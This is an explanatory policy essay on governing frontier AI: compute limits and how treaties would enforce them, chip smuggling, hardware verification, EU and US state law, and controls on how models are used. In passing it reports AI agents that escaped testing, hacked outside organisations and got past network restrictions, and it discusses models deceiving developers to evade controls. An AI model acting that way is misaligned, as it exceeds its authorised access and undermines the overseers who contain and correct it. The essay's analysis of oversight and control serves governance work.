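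Some of the year's events support them. After their incidents, OpenAI and the British institute mostly took ordinary computer security measures. An agent that escapes from one company's systems has to get into somebody else's to do much harm, so every organisation that improves its defences reduces the danger. Tech Policy Press' *The real lesson of OpenAI's rogue agent isn't alignment* argues that no company can secure AI agents alone, and calls for the kind of cooperation that has long kept the internet working.

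However, the case for resilience is strongest for harms that leave most of society intact. A bank that loses money to fraud can improve its checks and make the next fraud harder. Humanity couldn't recover from extinction, so defences against it would have to work the first time. They might also face an opponent that, unlike a flood, adapts and searches for their weakest point. That opponent could be a person with a capable model or a model that was out of control.

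The balance between attack and defence also differs between dangers. When someone finds a flaw in a program, its maker can often send a fix to millions of computers within days. A new pathogen is much harder to deal with, because scientists have to develop a vaccine, factories have to make billions of doses, and people have to accept them. Someone could therefore be optimistic about AI and cybersecurity and still worry about AI and biology.

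Slow adoption is also only partly reassuring. It delays AI's effects on hospitals and banks, but the September incident happened inside the company building the model. If AI becomes dangerous mainly by speeding up AI research, the organisations that matter most will be the few that adopt it first.

Resilience and restriction can also support each other. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. It proposes equipping them to fix weaknesses before the ability to exploit them becomes widespread. The plan depends on that ability spreading slowly enough for defenders to act, so a limit that delayed it by only a year could still be valuable if people spent the year repairing software. OpenAI also proposes safety duties for developers and slowing frontier development when necessary.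 It sells AI to defenders, so it has a commercial interest in part of this plan, but the reasoning seems sound.

### How far does the argument go?

Sastry and colleagues reason that rules on applications can't be enough if models can cause irreversible harm, if some copies will escape control, or if the danger can start before release. This part of their reasoning is hard to fault. A critic has to deny the premises or argue that resilience would deal with whatever the rules missed.

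This argument supports some government control over development, but not necessarily over compute. Safety rules for a virus laboratory mostly concern what people do there, and a government can enforce them without restricting the sale of microscopes. Similarly, a government could require AI developers to guard their weights against theft or to test models during training, without limiting anyone's supply of chips. Sastry and colleagues call tracking the inputs to AI "one method" of monitoring development. Their separate argument for choosing compute is that it is easier to detect and measure than data or ideas.

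Controlling compute might not be enough either. If a few dozen chips can run a stolen model, a regulator who watches only large clusters will miss it. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that compute governance is less effective for small deployments, especially when anyone can download the weights. People can compress a model to run on weaker hardware, or make it less safe with a little extra training. Once a model has been trained, the ease of copying it therefore undermines chip controls as well as application rules. Before then, chip controls might still prevent or delay a dangerous model if a government were willing to refuse chips to its own companies.

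The two sides disagree less about policy tools than their arguments suggest. Frazier and Reddie want regulators to concentrate on context, but they accept compute thresholds as a trigger for closer scrutiny of a model's training data and intended uses. They also expect any effective system to combine several approaches. Sastry and colleagues want rules on deployment as well as development.

### Disagreements about likelihood

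Much of the remaining dispute is about how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose two people agree that a certain control on development would halve the risk of human extinction. One thinks the risk is 10% and the other thinks 0.01%. With a world population of about eight billion, the first expects the control to save 400 million lives on average and the second expects 400,000. The first will therefore accept a burden from the control that is a thousand times as large.

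Even 400,000 lives would justify a good deal of regulation, so sceptics often object to the calculation itself. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Sceptics can also argue that the control might create its own dangers, such as a concentration of power, which a fair calculation would have to include.

Two other people might both put the risk at 10% and still disagree about compute. One might think limits on training would halve the risk, while the other expects developers to evade them and would rather focus on securing model weights. More incidents like those of 2026 would do little to settle this disagreement. Evidence about chip smuggling or the cost of training a capable model would help more.

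Politicians often mix the two kinds of disagreement. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that President Trump believes fears about AI are overblown, which is a view about likelihood. But the reason he gave reporters for not "putting on brakes" was the United States' lead over China. That is an objection to the downsides of slowing down, and it could apply even if the fears were justified.

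Sastry and colleagues recommend using compute controls only for risks that justify acting in advance. Someone who thinks no AI risk justifies this can accept the recommendation and still oppose every control the paper describes.

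## Can limits on compute be enforced?

No treaty limits how much compute a developer may use, so nobody has experience of enforcing one. The evidence comes from studies of how inspectors might do it, and from American export controls, which are easier to enforce but are still evaded.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) review eight proposals for enforcing an international agreement on AI. They reason that inspectors would have to oversee every collection of chips large enough to break the limit. This would mean keeping monitored chips from doing prohibited work, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. Failure at any of these tasks could allow a forbidden training run.

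### Known chips, new chips and hidden chips

Inspectors would control the chips they know about through continuous access to the data centres. Tamper-proof cameras, meters on the power and network cables, and functions built into the chips would help them check what the chips were doing. Operators would declare their computing jobs, and inspectors could rerun some to see whether they got the same results. If doubts remained, inspectors could have the chips switched off and check that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough, because an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one point. That seems right, provided someone notices a violation in time.

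Controlling new chips depends on the narrow supply chain. Officials would follow each AI chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to a monitored data centre, and normally wouldn't let it go anywhere else. If they couldn't track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, since it would be too large and complex.

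A lower compute threshold makes both of these tasks more expensive, because more organisations could break the limit. But it doesn't make them fundamentally harder, since inspectors deal with each chip individually.

Governments would declare most of their chips when they joined an agreement, and inspectors would have to search for the rest. Small sites are harder to find than large ones because they look much like ordinary buildings, employ fewer people and use less electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore conclude that the search for hidden chips would be the first check to fail as violations came to need less compute. Inspectors could then oversee only the chips that governments had declared.

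This analysis covers only technical feasibility, not legal and commercial obstacles or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Any of these could cause an agreement to fail well before the technical limits mattered.

### How many chips would a forbidden run need?

In training, an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is roughly 40% of its top speed. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so in that time one chip performs

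(4 × 10¹⁴) × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

Dividing the size of a training run by this figure gives the number of chips the run needs. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100s with about 10 megawatts (MW), so multiplying the number of chips by about one kilowatt gives the power required.

| Size of training run (FLOP) | H100 chips needed for 100 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 290 MW |
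| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 2.9 MW |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.29 MW |

Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW. A 100-day training run on H100s would reach that level at about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use nearly 30 MW, while one of 10²⁵ would use nearly 3 MW. A longer run would need fewer chips for the same compute, but would give investigators more time to discover it.

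The 10 MW figure comes from a single study, in which software examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But newer chips do more computation per watt, so larger training runs will fit into sites below 10 MW. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will also be achievable at such sites in about a year.

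The number of sites to search also grows quickly as the size threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. An inspectorate could plausibly visit every site above 10 MW. A 0.1 MW data centre uses about as much electricity as a mid-sized business, of which there are millions.

Sales records and company documents can help trace chips that satellites can't locate. Epoch AI located the sites that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites and relied on public sources. It traced 15.7 million chips (78%) to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for.

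Most of those million chips are probably doing ordinary work for companies nobody has asked about them. But a million H100s could do about 35 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once, or about 3,500 of 10²⁴. The records therefore can't rule out a secret project of any of these sizes, even if the satellite evidence makes a large one unlikely.

A government that hid a site would be harder to catch. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody could completely rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. In 100 days, 100,000 H100s could perform 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

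Whether a government can enforce a limit on compute depends on whom it is trying to stop. It could probably enforce a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP on today's leading developers, whose data centres are very large and well known. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on everyone in the world would be far harder to enforce, and a hostile state might evade either limit.

### What treaty proposals ask of inspectors

Four of the eight proposals set numerical limits. The strictest is a 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the estimated training compute for GPT-4. It would also ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP and have inspectors monitor training runs from 10²² FLOP upwards. Monitoring would cover any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which fit into two ordinary AI servers.

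Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a ban above 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti and colleagues, and separately Anthony Aguirre, would set the ban at 10²⁷ and require licences from 10²⁵. Koopmanschap and Barten list the enforcement measures in each proposal:

| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | H100s for a 100-day run at the limit | Main checks on known chips | Ways to find hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 290 | Chips gathered in monitored sites, resident and short-notice inspections, reruns of declared jobs | Satellites, aircraft, power records, whistleblowers, interviews, monitoring of researchers' employment |
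| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 2,900 | On-site and short-notice inspections, cameras, licences built into chips | None listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 290,000 | On-site inspections, approval before training, off-switches | Satellites, aircraft, power records |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 290,000 | Cryptographic proof of training, approval before training, off-switches | None listed |

Scher and colleagues ask by far the most of inspectors, which makes sense when 290 chips are enough for a violation. Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal has a gap in how it would detect violations, because a cluster of 2,900 chips would be well below the size that satellites reliably detect. The same gap matters less for Aguirre's proposal, because other governments would very probably notice a 290 MW site whether or not the treaty required anyone to look for it.

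Both proposals with a 10²⁷ FLOP ban also limit computing speed. A run at Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 116 days. At Miotti and colleagues' limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, the same run would take more than three years. For a single computing system, their speed limit is therefore much stricter than their 10²⁷ FLOP ban.

Negotiators would have to weigh how easily inspectors can enforce a limit now against how long it will stay useful. A limit of 10²⁴ is much harder to police than one of 10²⁷, but it lasts longer as training methods improve. At the same threefold rate, each tenfold cut adds about two years, but it also makes the smallest forbidden cluster ten times smaller.

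### Which hardware mechanisms are ready?

Chips that could report or limit their own use would reduce the need for inspectors in every data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how close they are to practical use. Some, such as inspections, don't require changing the chips.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, power metering, site inspections, export controls |
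| Near term | Chip registries, location checks by software |
| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant counting of operations, proof of training, built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that can start only with cryptographic approval from several parties |

The methods in the top row work best when most people cooperate. For example, software can distinguish AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, using signs such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested it on users who are trying to fool it.

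Counting operations on the chip itself would suit a compute limit especially well, because inspectors wouldn't have to trust the developer's figures. Nvidia's H100 chip already contains counters, but they were designed to help engineers find faults, not to resist tampering. One proposed design would spread thousands of tiny security blocks across a chip, taking up less than 1% of its area. Each block would hold an allowance that ran down as the chip worked. When it ran out, the chip would stop working until it received a new licence.

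There is no working prototype of an on-chip mechanism for enforcing compute limits. Leading chip companies would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop one, and it would take about four more years to become widespread. If they started now, in December 2026, it would be widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Many older chips without it would still be in use then.

Proof of training would let inspectors check whether a developer has described a training run truthfully. The chips would save occasional snapshots of the model's weights. Inspectors could then repeat short stretches of the training from one snapshot and check that they arrive at the next. Researchers have published protocols for this but haven't yet made them both secure and efficient.

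Any enforcement mechanism on a chip has to withstand an owner who may want to defeat it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the mechanism needn't be impossible to break. For companies, it only has to make cheating more expensive than complying. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a few chips, but doing so on thousands would be impractical, and inspectors might find the traces. Nuclear inspectors also look for signs of tampering.

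The paper concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are also the least mature. This is a serious problem, but it may not rule out a treaty, because the arrangement Koopmanschap and Barten describe could fall back on resident inspectors and the power switch. Governments wouldn't have to wait for a new generation of chips, but until those chips were available they would have to accept much more intrusive inspections, and many would probably refuse.

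### Smuggling and the Megaspeed investigation

Export controls are only a partial test of whether officials can keep track of new chips, because officials approve a sale but have no routine way to check where the chips go afterwards.

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he had long denied the smuggling. He also said Nvidia cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that he maintained the company had complied with the export controls.

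Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips for its data centres. The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 over possible diversion of chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Officials asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and made an on-site check in Singapore that June. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list the same month. Huang testified that Nvidia had learned at some point that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres.

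The Department of Justice (2026) now leads the criminal investigation, which it confirmed on 17 November in a joint statement with the Commerce Department. The statement did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia, and Megaspeed denies any. On 8 December, CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026) reported that federal prosecutors had charged the head of a Chinese electronics company with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. The newly public indictment alleges that the executive did this on Megaspeed's behalf, according to Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026), but no court has yet tested the allegation.

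The investigation produced results through ordinary methods such as company records and a site visit. But at least 23 months passed between its start and the public charge, and in that time someone with enough chips could have completed about seven 100-day training runs. Prosecution may deter smugglers, but it is a poor way to stop someone from training a particular model.

The number of chips smuggled into China is hard to estimate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes an assessment that diversion has been "relatively small and insignificant". It may be insignificant for the export controls, since a rival with a modest number of smuggled chips is still short of compute.

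A limit meant to prevent a catastrophe would have to meet a higher standard than export controls. An export-control official might be satisfied with a leak of 1%, but that would be too much for an inspector enforcing a ban. If smugglers diverted 1% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and each was about as fast as an H100, the 202,000 missing chips would be enough for seven training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once, or about 700 runs of 10²⁴.

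### Checking where a chip is

Location checks would help officials notice a diverted chip sooner. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. If the server were in Singapore, a reply that quick would show that the chip was not in mainland China.

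A network of a few dozen servers for checking chips' locations would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, according to an estimate in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The H100 already has security features that could support these checks. A location check wouldn't reveal what a chip was doing or who was renting it. It also depends on the chip replying, but if many chips from one shipment stopped replying, officials would know which shipment to investigate.

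The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. The options include timed signals, inspections of the buyer's premises and statements from the companies involved. These vary widely in reliability. For example, a smuggler could presumably sign a false statement.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives privately said the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

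The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the bill in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this version allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so a buyer might have time to move incriminating equipment. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sensible, and nuclear inspectors use random or short-notice inspections for the same reason. The Commerce Department would choose which methods to require and would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose them.

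By July, lawmakers were trying to put the bill and two other export-control measures into the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Chinese government denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On the day of Huang's testimony, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, signalled support for a slate of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In his opening statement, Scott said of any route by which advanced chips reach China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Chip Security Act had not become law by 3 December.

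Even if it does, the bill will share the main limit of the export controls, which is that they don't cover chips that American developers use at home. The bill could still help a later agreement, because chip companies would have to build and test a tracking system that governments could extend to other chips.

### Training across many sites

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, used a simulation to show that spreading training over many small sites weakens rules based on cluster size, though the cost of training this way rises steeply with the training threshold. Rahman recommends several countermeasures and expects them to work best together.

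Rahman proposes a chip registry with location checks. Distributed training is less efficient than training in one place and so needs more chips, which makes it harder to do with unregistered ones. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require a cluster to register if it is faster than 16 H100s. Rahman would also require registration for any cluster with more high-bandwidth memory than 16 H100s have, which is 1,280 gigabytes. Ordinary research workstations have far less memory than that.

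Whistleblower rewards need no new technology. An operation with many sites needs many people to buy, install and maintain the equipment, and any of them could report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would offer similar rewards for information about illegal chip exports. Rahman suggests doing the same for unauthorised training runs.

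Financial investigators could look for large or unexplained purchases of AI hardware, much as they look for money laundering. Inspectors could also visit suspicious sites at short notice. The last arms-control treaty between the United States and Russia allowed each country to inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. Rahman considers short-notice inspections particularly effective against distributed training, because evidence from one site might expose the rest. But some training runs can continue after losing a few sites, so Rahman recommends coordinating inspections across all suspected sites rather than visiting them one by one.

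Rahman rates the registry and the whistleblower rewards as highly effective against private groups. Against a government, the registry's rating falls to medium and the rewards' rating falls to low. The rewards are less effective because one country's scheme can't easily reach people working on another country's secret project. Short-notice inspections require the suspected government to let the inspectors in. A refusal would give other governments good reason for suspicion, but they would still need to have agreed on what to do next, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave open.

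## What can rules on developers, models and model use add?

A government that can't enforce a limit on compute, or doesn't want one, can still use compute to decide whom to regulate. If a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and sells access to it in Europe and California, both the EU and California require the developer to plan for the model's dangers and report certain incidents. Neither limits how many chips the developer may own, so it could comply and still double its compute next year.

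Some of these rules cover how a company tests and guards its models, and others cover who may use a finished model and how.

### What the EU requires of frontier developers

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists loss of human control among the risks developers must address, along with cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. So, on paper at least, European law already covers the danger that most worries people who fear extinction from AI.

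The Act leaves open how much testing is enough. A voluntary Code of Practice supplies more detail, and a developer that doesn't sign it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), they have committed to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable.

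The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report, its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrective measures and impose fines. It can also ask a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

Three weeks later, on 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. The requests covered security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release.

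The AI Office may struggle to check the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person for each model that Epoch AI had listed above the EU's compute threshold by mid-2025, and there are more such models now.

### Does EU law cover a model that is still in testing?

The Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. In September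 Google disclosed that a Gemini model had also entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

The Commission told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Some lawyers disagree, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, described the Act to Soares as product legislation, built around ideas such as "placing on the market". It is unclear how such a law applies to a model that was never for sale but has interfered with somebody's real computers.

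The Commission's reading makes sense for a model that the developer later sells, because if the duty to guard the weights began only on launch day, a thief might already have them. The reading is harder to apply to a model that never reaches the market. OpenAI abandoned the model that got past its network restrictions in September, and a company in that position could argue that it never became the model's provider.

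Internal deployment raises a related problem. Ansari cites research finding that the Act covers AI systems used inside a company, with only narrow exceptions, but nobody has worked out in detail how the duties would apply. According to one of the Act's recitals, the duties for models shouldn't apply to purely internal processes unless these are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. This exception would surely cover a developer that uses a model to tidy its meeting notes, but probably not one that uses a model to write most of the code for its next commercial model, though the developer might dispute that.

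Reporting has already failed at least once. In May, some of OpenAI's models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. Soares reports that OpenAI did not file the incident report that the Act required. Companies have some reason not to report incidents, because a report may give regulators evidence against them. Ansari discusses a proposal to borrow from aviation, which separates incident reporting from liability and has an independent body investigate. Whistleblowers can also report incidents, and the AI Office has set up a channel for them.

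### California and New York

California's SB 53 is clearer about internal use than the EU's Act. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The plan must cover the company's own use of its models, including the possibility that a model evades oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use.

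This gives Californian officials some information about models that no customer has seen. But the company writes the plan and makes the assessment, and the law doesn't let officials hold back a model they think is too dangerous. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue, whereas the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $300 million.

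The law's definition of a reportable incident is also rather narrow. A developer's loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. It can also count if the model deceives the developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that got around its network restrictions and hurt nobody might therefore go unreported, though officials would want to know about it. Developers have 15 days to report a qualifying incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

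New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Its duties are due to begin on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Where New York's text follows California's, it will apply to internal use in the same way and depend just as heavily on what companies find out about themselves. The federal task force that President Trump ordered to challenge state AI laws could target either law.

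### Regulating the company instead of the model

Restricting a single model may achieve little if its developer has another one ready. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can say it has shut the model down and moved to a different one.

The entity-based regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer would avoid this problem because it covers the whole company. Their $1 billion trigger is based on what a developer spent on broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend in the current one. Regulators could also examine how the company monitors the models it uses internally.

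They compare AI developers with banks. A regulator can approve a medicine as a product because what its maker does after the sale doesn't usually make it riskier, but regulators keep watching a bank because its mistakes can suddenly make a safe financial product dangerous. A frontier developer is more like the bank, since it keeps modifying its models, connecting them to new tools and using them in its own work.

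Regulating the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers often fine-tune or combine existing models, and requiring a full disclosure after every small change would make little sense. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies could instead report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they had found, and file an extra report before an especially risky decision.

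They also argue that training compute is becoming harder to define as a trigger. Runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, and it's unclear whether the repeated work should count. A company might use a large model to find a more efficient design, then use that design to train a powerful model below the threshold. Risks can also come from a combination of models. For example, a highly capable agent that lacks information about making pathogens might get it from a weaker model.

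Using dangerous capabilities as the trigger for regulation would avoid some of these problems but create a worse one. If discovering a dangerous capability brought a developer under the law, the developer would have a reason not to look for one.

A spending trigger has its own blind spots. Heim and Koessler's prices put the computing for a 10²⁶-FLOP run at about $70 million, so a company could pay for fourteen such runs before its computing bill reached $1 billion. Some invented developers show what each trigger would cover:

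| Developer | Trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP? | Spends over $1 billion a year? |
|---|---|---|
| Large company that gets its best results from small models and heavy use of inference | No | Yes |
| Start-up with a $200 million budget and one very large training run | Yes | No |
| Small group that distils a capable model for $2 million | No | No |

The small group escapes both triggers, and it may be the most worrying of the three if the danger is a pathogen. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach might not be enough if highly dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to this. They would still want to regulate the largest companies, where new kinds of danger are likely to appear first.

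A company might also divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Proponents of the limit reply that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. Deciding what counts as AI research may be a harder practical problem. An inspector can count chips, but would need an accountant's help to decide whether a search engineer's salary belongs in the total.

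Lawmakers can combine the two triggers, as California has done with its compute threshold and revenue limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider it a sensible intermediate step to use a compute trigger but apply the duties to the whole company. They leave open which duties to impose, a choice that matters at least as much as the trigger. The duties could range from publishing safety information, to appointing a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, to undergoing constant inspections, as nuclear power stations do.

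### Watching and limiting how people use a model

A company that runs a model for customers over the internet can see and control much of what they do with it. Ansari examined twenty ways to govern AI at inference, using the technical documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 2026.

The simplest methods monitor accounts. All four companies identify their customers in some way and count the tokens each one uses. They also keep records in case they have to investigate abuse. OpenAI kept them for 30 days by default, though some customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. For certain powerful models, Google kept prompts and responses for 60 days, whatever the model's own developer did. An investigator who learned of an attack six weeks afterwards might therefore find the evidence at Google but not at OpenAI.

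It is harder to verify which model a company is running. A developer could submit a cautious model for evaluation and then serve customers a different one. To guard against this, a special processor can calculate a digital fingerprint of the software and weights it has loaded, and sign it with a secret key built into the hardware. A regulator can then compare this fingerprint with that of the model the testers examined, and the two won't match if even one weight has changed.

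Google already rents out computers with this kind of protection, and some Nvidia chips support it. But none of the four companies offered such proof through its ordinary model service, so Ansari estimates that the method is two to three years away. It would also prove only what one machine was running, and a company could be running another model on the machine next to it.

Enforcement can be gradual. A provider might first limit how many requests a suspicious customer can make, then suspend the account and finally close it. It can also filter the model's answers or restrict the tools an agent may use. Ansari identifies seven controls as the core of a national regime, including customer identification, limits on use and the power to suspend a deployment. An international agreement would rely more on verification, because each government would need a reason to trust the others' evidence.

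### What does "currently deployable" mean?

Ansari rates fifteen of the twenty mechanisms as "currently deployable", meaning that at least one major provider already has the basic technology in commercial use. A mechanism can get this rating even if it is incomplete, an outsider couldn't trust its results or a determined opponent could defeat it.

Providers sell tools that test a model and report the results, so evaluation reporting gets the highest rating. But a regulator who reads the report has to trust the company that ran the test. Ansari's rating for reports that an outsider could verify cryptographically implies five to ten more years of research.

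The ratings also involve some judgement. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms and agreed on five. The other two were both among the fifteen, and the second rater placed each one step further from readiness, which would have reduced the total to thirteen. Fifteen is therefore best read as an approximate count, though the general picture would be the same with thirteen.

Ansari separately assesses how well each of the twenty mechanisms resists opponents with different levels of resources. Thirteen are adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, six against a more capable user, and three against one with the resources of a state.

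None of the measures is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, because a state with its own copy of the model and its own computers has no provider to record its requests or close its account. Seventeen are inadequate and three offer partial protection. Even the partial ratings may be too high. For example, limits on the number of requests are rated partial because a state might still need commercial services to operate at a large scale, but a military laboratory with enough chips of its own wouldn't need them.

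Someone who can retrain a model may be able to remove the safeguards in its weights, because fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. A separate filter or an account limit can remain in place as long as the modified model still runs on a platform that somebody else controls.

Open-weight models fall largely outside this system. A cloud company can at least identify a customer who rents its computers to run one, but if someone runs the model at home, there are no accounts or provider logs, and nobody can cut off access. Ansari treats this as a limit on the ratings, which rest on evidence from commercial providers, and suggests that governments would have to rely on controlling hardware instead. Hardware controls would do very little about a compressed model on a gaming computer unless they covered gaming computers too.

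### Following one model through four stages

Suppose an American developer plans to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and sell access to it in the EU. This is fifty times the EU's threshold, so the developer must notify the Commission. Officials then know which company to question, possibly months before there is a model to test. They can ask how the developer will guard the weights and contain the model during training. But they can't find out whether the model will be good at hacking, because the developer doesn't know.

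Before release, testers discover that the model can break into well-protected networks and that a little fine-tuning stops it from refusing criminal requests. The notification could not have revealed either fact. The developer decides to keep the weights private and to offer the full hacking ability only to security companies whose identity it has checked. The AI Office can demand access and test the model itself, but neither its testers nor the developer's can tell who will try to misuse the model.

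A provider first sees signs of misuse in its account records. Twelve customers sign up in the same week with the same payment card, and each asks for help with a small part of a program. Each request looks harmless, but the parts together make a program for attacking a hospital's network. The provider connects the accounts and suspends them all. It also tells its evaluation team, which, before the next model comes out, adds a test for attacks split among several users.

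Meanwhile, the Dutch maker of the CV-screening tool builds the same model into its product. The provider sees what look like thousands of ordinary requests to score job applications, and evaluations of the model's hacking skills would not have revealed the tool's bias against women with career gaps. Only the Dutch company, which must collect results from its customers once the AI Act's product rules apply, can see that bias.

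These arrangements depend on the model staying with the provider and going on sale. If a thief copied the weights a week before release, the account controls would be useless against the thief, though the authorities would at least know from the evaluation what the stolen model could do. If the developer kept the model for its own research, there would be no customers to monitor and no product to inspect. Officials would have to rely on the notification, any evaluation they could require, and the rules for internal use. Lawyers dispute those rules in Europe, and California leaves them largely to the company to apply.

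## What does each approach cost, and what new dangers does it create?

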